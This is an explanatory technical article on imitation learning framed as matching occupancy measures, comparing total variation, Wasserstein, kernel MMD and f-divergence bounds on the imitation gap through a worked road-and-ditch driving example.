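# Imitation learning as distribution matching: occupancy measures, integral probability metrics and the learned reward

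## Policies, rewards and the distribution of visited states

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from demonstrations, which record what an expert observed and did while performing it. The expert may be another program or a person, such as someone steering a car or guiding a robot arm. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, mentions judging how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can do but few could write down as a rule.

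Distribution matching trains a learner to encounter the same situations as often as the expert does over a whole run, and to act the same way in them. This is a broader goal than choosing the expert's actions in the situations the expert met. The algorithm compares the expert's distribution of situations and actions, called its occupancy measure, with the learner's, and trains the learner on a reward derived from the difference.

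### The decision process

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), a distribution p₀ over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the time step or earlier history.

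The return of a run is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less: R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of a reward now. J(π) is the expected return of policy π, averaged over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high J. In imitation learning, the learner never sees R and has only the demonstrations. Its success is measured by the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the true reward.

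A toy example has two states, road and ditch. The car starts on the road, and at each step the driver either goes straight, which keeps it on the road, or swerves, which puts it in the ditch. Once in the ditch, the car stays there whatever the driver does. The expert always drives straight, while the learner swerves with probability 0.1 at each step on the road. The discount factor is 0.9.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

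Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. The learner needs no simulator, no reward and no further contact with the expert. However, this objective scores the policy only in states the expert visited. A small error such as a misaligned grasp can lead the robot to observations that no demonstration contains, so low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own, as *Physical AI* warns. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) states that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. For robotics, that now seems a little harsh. *Physical AI* also reports tasks that policies learned from human demonstrations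 solved and the competing reinforcement-learning methods did not, and it advises checking the coverage of the data before blaming supervised learning itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to turn that reward into a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inference problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to find the reward function that the observed behaviour optimises. Many IRL algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a reinforcement-learning problem each time they revise the reward. But Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics the learner has never met, whereas a cloned policy depends on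 the dynamics of its training environment.

Demonstrations in one environment do not determine a unique reward. In the road example, any reward that depends only on the state and is higher on the road than in the ditch makes straight driving optimal, whether the values are 1 and 0 or 1 and 0.99. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that rewards along paths the expert never took can also have any values, as long as those paths come out worse than the expert's.

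### The occupancy measure

Neither the cloning objective nor a reward function states where a policy will spend its time. The occupancy measure does. It is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes ρ a probability distribution. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the numbers (1 − γ)γᵗ form a geometric distribution over time steps. Suppose γ = 0.9, and every drive has a 10% chance of ending after each step. Then ρ(s,a) is the probability that, at the last step of the drive, the car is in state s and the driver chooses a.

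The learner is still on the road at step t only if it has gone straight t times in a row, which has probability 0.9ᵗ. The discount contributes another 0.9ᵗ, and the product is 0.81ᵗ. The learner's share of discounted time on the road is therefore

0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.526.

The learner spends 52.6% of its time on the road and 47.4% in the ditch. Splitting the road time by action gives its full occupancy measure. The table shows this alongside the occupancy measures of the expert and of a driver who swerves as soon as possible. The two actions in the ditch share a column because they have the same effect.

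| Driver | Road, straight | Road, swerve | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learner (swerves with probability 0.1) | 47.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| Always swerves | 0% | 10% | 90% |

On the expert's states, the learner makes the wrong decision one time in ten. It spends 5.3% of its discounted time swerving and, as a result, 47.4% in the ditch. The second figure is γ/(1 − γ) = 9 times the first, and this multiplier grows as the horizon lengthens. The time spent in the ditch depends on the environment as well as the policy. If the ditch returned the car to the road after one step, the same learner would spend 8.3% of its time there.

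### Why equal occupancy means equal return

The expected return depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. Writing out the expectation at each step and then exchanging the order of the sums gives

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s,a)

= Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ R(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

= 1/(1 − γ) × Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ(s,a) R(s,a).

The exchange is valid because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The last line is the average reward under ρ, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step on the road and 0 for every step in the ditch. The expert's average reward is 1 and its return is 10. The learner's average reward is 0.526 and its return is 5.26, so the imitation gap is 4.74.

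Now subtract the learner's return from the expert's:

J(expert) − J(learner) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ [ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_L(s,a)] R(s,a),

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the two occupancy measures. If they are equal, every bracket is zero and the gap vanishes whatever R may be. The learner need not know the reward, guess at it or understand what the expert was after. This is the whole case for matching distributions.

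Conversely, two policies that earn the same expected return under every reward function have the same occupancy measure. To see this, take a reward of 1 for a single state-action pair and 0 for all the others. The expected return is then that pair's occupancy divided by 1 − γ, so policies with equal returns under every such reward have equal occupancies. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, discuss this as an extreme case. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards, and they use single-pair rewards as the basis when the apprentice knows essentially nothing about which policies are better. Such an apprentice has to match the full occupancy measure, but one who knows that the reward depends only on speed and collisions does not.

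The argument covers only expected return, for rewards that depend on the current state and action, with a fixed environment and discount factor. No real learner makes the two occupancy measures exactly equal, and how much the expected returns can differ when the measures are close depends on how one measures the distance between them.

### Which distributions a policy can produce

Plenty of distributions over state-action pairs are not the occupancy measure of any policy. No driver can spend half the time in the ditch without ever having swerved. The general condition is the flow constraint, which must hold for every state s:

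Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ ρ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′).

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe the equation as conservation of probability mass. Some mass enters at the starting states, and the dynamics carry the rest forward. The derivation separates step 0 from the sum that defines ρ. Step 0 contributes (1 − γ)p₀(s). At any later step, the probability of being in s is the sum, over the possible previous pairs, of each pair's probability times its chance of leading to s. Shifting the time index back by one turns these terms into γ times the occupancy of the previous pairs, weighted by the same chances, which is the second half of the equation. The learner's share of time in the ditch satisfies the equation. No drive starts there, and mass arrives only from swerving and from the ditch itself, so the share should be 0.9 × (0.053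 + 0.474) = 0.474.

The constraint is linear in ρ, so any weighted average of two non-negative solutions is also a solution. The possible occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, which is a polytope (a flat-sided shape with corners) when there are finitely many states and actions. In the road example, with the ditch actions lumped together, this set is a line segment from the expert's occupancy measure to that of the driver who always swerves. Policies are more awkward to search over because the expected return, though always linear in ρ, can be nonlinear in the policy. For example, a driver who swerves with probability p has an expected return of 1/(0.1 + 0.9p).

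Maximising reward over occupancy measures is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve quickly. Syed and colleagues also wrote the imitation problem as a linear program. Their method ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier algorithms on simulated grids, but in a driving simulator it found worse policies than a slower algorithm when the expert was far from optimal.

Solving for ρ is useful only if one can get back to a policy, and a theorem in the same paper supplies the return path. Take any non-negative ρ that satisfies the flow constraint, and define

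π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′).

Then ρ is the occupancy measure of π. Conversely, the occupancy measure of any stationary policy satisfies the flow constraint, and the same formula recovers the policy from it.

The proof fixes π and uses a finer version of the flow constraint, in which the mass that arrives in s divides among the actions in the proportions π(a|s). The policy's true occupancy measure satisfies these finer equations, and so does the original ρ, because of how the formula defines π. The two are therefore equal if the equations have only one solution. Syed and colleagues get uniqueness from a standard fact about matrices, but it can also be shown directly. If we subtract one solution from another, the starting term cancels, and the difference equals γ times the result of applying one step of the policy and the dynamics to it. Such a step cannot increase the total absolute size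 of the difference. That total is then at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero, so the two solutions are the same.

Ho and Ermon started their derivation from this theorem, which let them search over a convex set instead of over policies, and so apply convex duality. The theorem also holds under their conventions, which differ from those here. They minimise costs and, like Syed and colleagues, omit the factor 1 − γ, so their measure gives expected discounted visits and sums to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the road example.

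They also state that π is the *only* policy with occupancy measure ρ. This needs a small qualification because the formula divides by the time spent in s, so it recovers the policy only in states where that time is above zero, as Zhu and colleagues note. The road expert never enters the ditch, so its occupancy measure contains no information about what it would do there. The correspondence is one-to-one if policies that differ only in states they never visit count as the same policy. Villin and colleagues adopt a similar convention for the narrower case of states that no policy can reach. They assume that every policy takes the same arbitrary actions there, which leaves trajectories and values unchanged. A worse driver can reach a state like the ditch, so the missing information is harmless only as long as the imitator stays out of it.

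Human experts rarely follow stationary policies, because they remember, get tired and change plans. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates the result that, in both finite and continuous state spaces, for every policy, including those that depend on the past, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. A learner without memory can therefore match the expected return of an expert who uses memory.

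The stationary substitute may behave quite differently from the original policy on individual drives. For example, a lottery held before departure could give the wheel to the expert with probability 9/19 (47.4%) and otherwise to the driver who always swerves. Averaging their two rows of the table with these weights reproduces the learner's row exactly, and the expected return is again 5.26. Yet the lottery's car either crashes immediately or never crashes, while the learner's car may run off the road at any time. An occupancy measure does not record the order of events, so two policies with the same occupancy measure can differ in when events happen.

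### Three changes of distribution

An occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the environment. In imitation learning, it changes for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

The most familiar cause is the learner's own mistakes. The environment does not change, but the mistakes take the learner to states the expert avoided, as with the 47.4% in the ditch. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy-induced shift. Behaviour cloning does not detect this shift during training because its data come only from the expert. An algorithm that compares occupancy measures detects it if the algorithm can run the learner in the environment or estimate which states the learner would visit.

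Training a new policy on a learned reward also changes the distribution of visited states. The reward was fitted to the expert's data and to the states that the original learner visited. A new policy that starts from random behaviour will visit different states, and the reward's values in some of them may not be based on any data. For example, if the expert stayed on the road and the learner sometimes drove into the ditch, the reward has no basis for its value on a lay-by that neither of them used. This can happen even when the environment is unchanged and the new policy successfully maximises the learned reward.

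McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated such failures in tabular and continuous control tasks, using rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. They argue that the usual practice of judging a reward by the policy trained alongside it can miss the problem. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal retrained policies in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, although performance in the glucose task deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than during reward learning.

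The environment can also differ between demonstration and use. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, model this environment shift as two decision processes that share their states, actions and costs but may differ in their transition rules and starting states. The standard guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the two processes are the same. If the new dynamics lead the expert only to states absent from the demonstrations, even unlimited demonstration data cannot determine the right actions in those states. Gahlawat and colleagues stress that disturbances, an inaccurate model or an uncertain starting state will shift the distribution even under perfect imitation.

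If the road is icy, going straight ends in the ditch one time in ten. The expert, still driving straight, now spends 52.6% of its discounted time on the road and 47.4% in the ditch, the same split as the bad learner on a dry road. An observer could tell ice from bad driving only by recording the actions as well as the car's position, which would show that the expert never swerves. Ice changes the transition probabilities and therefore the flow constraint. No policy can now spend more than 52.6% of its discounted time on the road, so none can match the expert's dry-road occupancy measure. A reward of 1 for each step on the road would still favour driving straight, but this helps only if the learner recovered that reward rather than one of the many others that fit the dry-road data equally well.

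## Measuring the difference: classes of test functions

A learner whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's can still earn far less than the expert if the reward depends on the states and actions where the two differ. A useful measure of closeness should therefore account for the possible rewards. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) do this by comparing the averages of functions under the two distributions, and a reward is one such function.

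### The definition and the bound

Choose a class F of functions that assign a number to every state-action pair. Average each function once under the expert's occupancy measure and once under the learner's. The IPM is the largest difference between the two averages that any function in the class produces:

d_F(ρ_E, ρ_L) = sup | Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_E(s,a) f(s,a) − Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_L(s,a) f(s,a) |, over all f in F.

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest difference, or the value that the differences approach from below if there is no largest one. The members of F are the test functions. Müller (1997) introduced the name "integral probability metric" in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, replacing the less intuitive "probability metrics with a ζ-structure". The word "integral" refers to the averages, which are integrals when the states are continuous.

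If the true reward R belongs to F, the imitation gap is at most the IPM divided by 1 − γ. The proof takes two lines:

J(expert) − J(learner) = 1/(1 − γ) × [Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_E(s,a) R(s,a) − Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ρ_L(s,a) R(s,a)]

≤ 1/(1 − γ) × d_F(ρ_E, ρ_L).

The first line is the formula for the gap from the previous section, and the second holds because the supremum is taken over a class of functions that includes R. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use the same argument for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They call the averages moments and describe a large family of imitation algorithms as different ways of matching them.

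Tightening this bound requires knowing more about the reward. If some function in F attains the largest difference, then either that function or its negative, taken as the true reward, produces a gap of exactly d_F/(1 − γ). If the class contains the negative of each of its members, the bound is therefore the learner's worst-case gap over all rewards in the class.

Choosing F thus means assuming something about the unknown reward. A larger class is a safer assumption, but adding functions can only raise the distance, so the guarantee becomes harder to achieve. The distance is useless if F contains only constant functions, because it is then always zero. It is also useless if F contains every function, because it is then infinite unless the two distributions are identical, as Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) point out in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary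 Classification*.

The assumption is a little weaker than it looks, because different classes can produce the same distance. Müller characterised the largest class that gives the same distance as F, which he called the maximal generator. It contains F, weighted averages of functions in F, their negatives, copies shrunk towards zero, copies shifted by a constant, and uniform limits of all these. The bound holds for any reward in this larger class. If R is too big to be in the class but R divided by 5 is in it, the gap is at most five times the original bound.

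### Bounded rewards and total variation

Let F contain every function with values between 0 and 1. The test function that separates the two occupancy measures best equals 1 wherever the expert spends more time than the learner and 0 everywhere else. It adds up all the expert's surpluses. Both measures sum to 1, so the surpluses equal the deficits, and the result is half the summed absolute difference:

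TV(ρ_E, ρ_L) = ½ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ |ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_L(s,a)|.

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Its maximal generator contains every function whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1, so rewards between −5 and −4 are just as acceptable as rewards between 0 and 1. (Müller's limit is 2 rather than 1, because he and Sriperumbudur and colleagues both use a total variation twice as large.)

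In the road example, the expert spends more time than the learner only on going straight on the road, which takes up all of the expert's time and 47.4% of the learner's, so the total variation is 0.526. With γ = 0.9, the imitation gap is at most 0.526/0.1 = 5.26 for any reward between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 for going straight on the road and 0 for everything else attains this bound. The earlier reward of 1 for every step on the road gave a gap of only 4.74, because the learner still received 1 on the step when it swerved.

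Total variation requires only that the reward be bounded. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, measure imitation with it because a small total variation means that the two policies perform almost equally well under every bounded reward. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games*, use the IPM form of total variation to connect it with adversarial imitation, where a learned reward takes the place of the best test function.

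But total variation ignores how similar two states are. Suppose the state is the car's distance from the centre line. The expert always stays at 1.50 metres and the learner at 1.51 metres, both safely on the road. The two distributions have no point in common, so the total variation is 1 and the bound on the gap is 10, the worst possible value. A learner that stayed a kilometre away from the road would get the same score. The bound is still correct, since a reward could be 1 at exactly 1.50 metres and 0 everywhere else, but few tasks have a reward like that.

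### Gradual rewards and the Wasserstein distance

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. The IPM over all such functions is the Wasserstein distance W1. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, W1 is also the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Some imitation algorithms work with a plan for moving the mass instead of with test functions. For distributions on a line, W1 is the area between their cumulative distribution functions.

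For the drivers at 1.50 and 1.51 metres, W1 is 0.01, so the gap is at most 0.1 for any reward that changes by no more than one unit per metre. This is far more informative than a bound of 10.

W1 requires a distance between the road and the ditch. Suppose it is 0.2, and we compare only states, not actions. The learner has 47.4% of its mass in the ditch, and all of it has to move 0.2 to reach the road, so W1 = 0.474 × 0.2 = 0.095. The gap is therefore at most 0.95 for 1-Lipschitz rewards, and a reward of 0.2 on the road and 0 in the ditch attains this bound.

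The Wasserstein bound of 0.95 is much smaller than the total variation bound of 5.26, but it covers far fewer rewards. A 1-Lipschitz reward can drop by at most 0.2 between the road and the ditch. The reward from the previous section drops by 1 over the same distance, five times that limit. Multiplying the bound by five gives 4.74, exactly the gap that reward produced.

When position is continuous, even rescaling W1 can fail to bound the gap in return. Suppose the road ends 2 metres from the centre line, the expert drives at 1.95 metres and the learner at 2.05. W1 is then 0.1, and the gap is at most 1 for any 1-Lipschitz reward. But if the reward is 1 on the road and drops to 0 at the edge, the expert earns 10 and the learner nothing. Because this reward jumps at the edge, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no multiple of W1 bounds the gap. Rewards that penalise crashes, falls or broken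 objects often jump in this way. In those tasks, a small Wasserstein distance is reassuring only if the learner also stays well away from the edge.

W1 also depends on how the designer measures distance. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres makes W1 a hundred times larger and lets the reward change by one unit per centimetre instead of one per metre. The unit of a single coordinate does no harm if the designer rescales the reward's slope to match. It is harder to decide how many metres of position should count as one radian of steering angle, or how far apart going straight and swerving are, and these choices determine which rewards count as gradual.

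### Rewards built from known features

Sometimes the designer knows which features the reward depends on but not how much each one matters. Let φ(s,a) be a list of these features, such as speed, distance to the car in front and whether a collision has occurred, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s,a). The average reward then depends on the occupancy measure only through the average of each feature.

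Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching these averages in 2004. *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018) identifies the class of rewards behind Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as all weighted sums whose weight vector has length at most 1. The weights that best separate the expert from the learner point along the difference between the two lists of averages, so the IPM is the Euclidean distance between the lists.

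In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire made the stronger assumption that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes sense if the designer knows that more of each feature is better. The largest shortfall then occurs when all the weight is on the feature where the learner trails the expert most. Their method omits the absolute value in the definition of the IPM, so this shortfall can be negative. If it is, the learner beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every reward in the class. This is possible only because the signs of the weights are known, whereas under Abbeel and Ng's class a surplus in some feature could lower the reward.

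Matching average features can also miss differences in behaviour. Suppose the only feature is speed, and the expert drives at a steady 50 kilometres an hour. A learner that spends half its time at 30 and half at 70 has the same average speed, so the distance is zero. The two are equally good under a reward linear in speed, but not under one that penalises departures from 50. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature would reveal the difference.

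Kim and Park's experiments give some idea of how much a poor choice of features can hurt performance. They used the raw observations and actions as features on nine simulated control tasks, the largest of which was a humanoid robot with 376 observation and 17 action dimensions. Both linear methods performed poorly, especially on the high-dimensional tasks, while two methods with richer reward classes came close to the expert. A reward that is linear in a joint angle is always higher at one extreme of the angle than in the middle, so it is a poor description of walking.

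### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(x,y) measures how similar two state-action pairs x and y are, so the designer doesn't have to list features. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. Sums of kernels centred on different points, with positive or negative weights, form a large family of functions. The family has a norm, which grows with a function's height and how sharply it bends.

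The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the IPM over the functions whose norm is at most 1, known as the unit ball of the kernel's function space. Its great convenience is that the supremum has an exact formula:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2 E[k(x,y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure, and y and y′ are independent draws from the learner's. The best test function, or witness function, also has a simple form. At any point z, it is proportional to the average similarity of z to the expert's points minus its average similarity to the learner's. Nobody has to search for it.

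With the linear kernel φ(x)·φ(y), the MMD is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature averages. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 also compares the averages of squares and products of features, so it would detect the driver who alternates between 30 and 70. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Even with a characteristic kernel, the bound still assumes that the reward lies in the unit ball. The road and the ditch are again 0.2 apart and compared by state. If σ = 1, their similarity is 0.96, and a function in the unit ball can drop by at most √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 0.28, from the road to the ditch. The MMD is then 0.133 and the gap at most 1.33. If σ = 0.04, the similarity is 0.37, the largest possible drop is 1.12, and the bound rises to 5.33. The width of the kernel therefore limits how quickly the reward can change,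 much as the metric does for W1.

| Rewards covered | Distance | Largest drop from road to ditch | Value | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward on state-action pairs, from 0 to 1 | Total variation | 1 | 0.526 | 5.26 |
| Any reward on states, from 0 to 1 | Total variation | 1 | 0.474 | 4.74 |
| 1-Lipschitz rewards on states | W1 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Unit ball, Gaussian kernel on states, σ = 1 | MMD | 0.28 | 0.133 | 1.33 |
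| Unit ball, Gaussian kernel on states, σ = 0.04 | MMD | 1.12 | 0.533 | 5.33 |

With only two states, every bound that doesn't depend on actions is 4.74 times the largest permitted drop. The learner is the same in every row, so the bounds differ only because the classes allow different rewards.

In Kim and Park's experiments, the method based on Gaussian kernels matched or outperformed Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), with gains of up to 41% when demonstrations were scarce. They used the sum of two Gaussian kernels and set the widths by a rule of thumb based on the median squared distance between data points. The rule worked on all nine tasks, though it accounts only for the spread of the data and not for how sharply the task's reward changes.

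### Distances computed from ratios

Many imitation algorithms, GAIL among them, use a different family of measures called f-divergences. These start from the ratio of two probabilities at each point instead of a difference between averages. For a convex function h with h(1) = 0, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ Q(x) h(P(x)/Q(x)).

Choosing h(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of P and Q from their average.

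KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. In the road example, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_L) is log(1/0.474) = 0.75, because the expert is always in one state-action pair and the learner is in that pair 47.4% of the time. KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E) is infinite, because the learner sometimes swerves and the expert never does. Minimizing KL(ρ_E‖ρ_L) penalizes a learner for neglecting anything the expert does, which encourages it to cover all the expert's behaviour even if it also does some things the expert would not. A learner that minimizes KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E) is penalized for doing what the expert does not, and tends to reproduce only part of the expert's behaviour.

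Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, classify the main algorithms by the divergence they minimise. Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visited. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, with a bonus for randomness. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimises KL(ρ_L‖ρ_E). GAIL and AIRL, the adversarial methods, compare states as well as actions, and they also use divergences that penalise un-expert-like behaviour more than cloning's does. To find out which difference matters, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a version of AIRL that minimises KL(ρ_E‖ρ_L), the same direction as cloning but over whole occupancy measures. They concluded from tests on simulated robots that matching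 the states accounts for most of the adversarial methods' advantage.

Ratios become uninformative when the two distributions do not overlap. For the drivers at 1.50 and 1.51 metres, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2, its maximum. Moving the learner to 15 metres changes neither. Sriperumbudur and colleagues set every f-divergence to infinity in this situation, partly by definition, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence computed from densities stays finite. Either way, the score does not help the learner, because small improvements do not change it. W1 would fall from 13.5 to 0.01 as the learner moved from 15 metres to 1.51. Kim and Park suspect that this lack of overlap is one reason GAIL deteriorated on several of their tasks when it had few demonstrations. They did not test this explanation separately, and they also attribute the deterioration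 to the imbalance between the small expert sample and the larger learner sample.

Total variation has the same weakness because it is an f-divergence as well as an IPM. With h(u) = ½|u − 1|, the formula above becomes half the summed absolute difference. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that only multiples of total variation belong to both families, apart from trivial cases such as the distance that is always zero. Every IPM is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The only f-divergences with both properties are multiples of total variation.

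An f-divergence can still bound the imitation gap, but usually through total variation. Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2). For KL(ρ_E‖ρ_L) = 0.75, it gives a total variation of at most 0.61 and a gap of at most 6.1 for rewards between 0 and 1, somewhat looser than the direct figure of 5.26. Ramponi and colleagues suggest the same approach for extending their total variation results to the divergences that algorithms minimise. The resulting guarantee covers all bounded rewards, however abruptly they change, which W1 cannot do, but it requires the divergence to be small.

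### Matching states without actions

Demonstrations do not always include actions. A video of someone opening a door shows where the hand goes but not the forces in the muscles. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys a large body of work on learning from such recordings. Many of these methods compare the learner's and demonstrator's state occupancy measures, which sum ρ(s,a) over the actions in each state.

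Comparing only state occupancies means using test functions that ignore the action. The bound carries over unchanged for rewards that depend only on the state. It can fail for other rewards, because policies with the same state occupancy can take different actions. Suppose the driver can go straight with or without honking, and the expert never honks while the learner always does. Both spend all their time on the road, so every distance between their state occupancies is zero. The total variation between their state-action occupancies is 1, and if honking forfeits the reward, the gap in return is 10.

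Some methods instead compare transitions, meaning the share of time a policy spends going from a state s to a next state s′. Suppose a road has two lanes and a car is equally likely to start in either. One driver changes lanes at every step and another never does. Each spends half the time in each lane, so their state occupancies are the same, but they have no transitions in common. Comparing transitions would not help with the horn, because both ways of going straight lead from the road to the road. It recovers the actions only when each transition has just one possible cause among the actions.

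Burnwal and colleagues report that algorithms typically match transitions when the imitator and expert have the same dynamics, and only states when their dynamics differ, because a slow robot cannot copy a fast one step by step. Matching only states is then an advantage, provided that the task depends on which states the robot reaches, not on how it moves between them.

A learner can sometimes use outside knowledge to fill in what the recordings omit. Zweig and Bruna study a learner that fully knows a game and the policy to imitate, then watches that policy play on a brighter monitor that makes every state look unfamiliar. It sees the states but not the key presses. Once it matches the new states to the old ones, it can read the actions from the policy it already knows. Zweig and Bruna prove that a polynomial number of observations is enough if the game's states are sufficiently distinguishable,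 with a guarantee that covers the full state-action occupancy.

### Matching the spread of returns

Even a perfect match of states and actions guarantees only the same average return. The lottery from the previous section has the same occupancy measure as the learner, so every IPM between them is zero. But with a reward of 1 for each step on the road, the lottery earns either 1 or 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5, while the learner's returns fall in between, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The difference matters to anyone who cares about bad outcomes, because the lottery averages 1 in the worse half of its drives and the learner averages 2.9.

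*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore compares the distributions of the return itself, using W1, which is 2.1 for the lottery and the learner. If the returns of two policies lie between 0 and H and their distributions are within ε in W1, then the average returns differ by at most ε and the variances by at most 4Hε. The average return over the worst fraction α of runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), differs by at most ε/α. Total variation would be a stricter test, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some tasks the number of demonstrations it requires grows exponentially with the length of the task.

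For this goal, the learner may need a policy with memory. A policy without memory can match any expert's occupancy measure but not always the distribution of its returns, as a three-step example from the same paper shows. The agent first moves to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert remembers its earlier reward and chooses the other one at the end, so its return is always 1. A policy that sees only the final state cannot do this. If it takes the zero-reward action with probability q, its return is 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability (1 − q)/2. Its W1 distance from the expert is 0.5 for every q, including q = 1/2, where its occupancy measure matches the expert's.

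The remedy is to let the policy depend on the reward collected so far as well as the current state. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this much memory is always enough to match the expert's return distribution exactly, and that rounding the collected reward introduces only a small error. They tested this on 50 small random decision processes with experts that use memory. With 10,000 demonstrations, ordinary behaviour cloning was still 0.068 away from the expert's return distribution on average, barely closer than with 300. Adding the collected reward as an input reduced the average distance to 0.005. When the experts had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004.

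These algorithms require a known reward, so they lose the main advantage of occupancy matching, which is that it works without one. If the reward is unknown, the learner can try to match the expert's return distribution under every reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step. Lazzati and Metelli show that a polynomial number of demonstrations contains enough information for this if the dynamics are known, but they do not give a practical algorithm for finding the policy.

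Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the unknown reward from the demonstrations and allow it to be random, so the same action in the same state can yield different rewards on different occasions. They object to using distances such as W1 for this purpose because a distance is symmetric. It measures how far apart two return distributions are but not which is better, whereas the aim of inverse reinforcement learning is to find rewards under which the expert is at least as good as the learner.

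Wu and colleagues express this with first-order stochastic dominance. The expert's return dominates the learner's if, for every threshold z, the expert is no more likely than the learner to end up with z or less. Everyone who prefers more reward to less would then choose the expert, whatever their attitude to risk. Neither the lottery nor the learner dominates the other, since the lottery is more likely to earn only 1 but also more likely to earn 10. Wu and colleagues fit the reward by reducing the total violation of the dominance condition.

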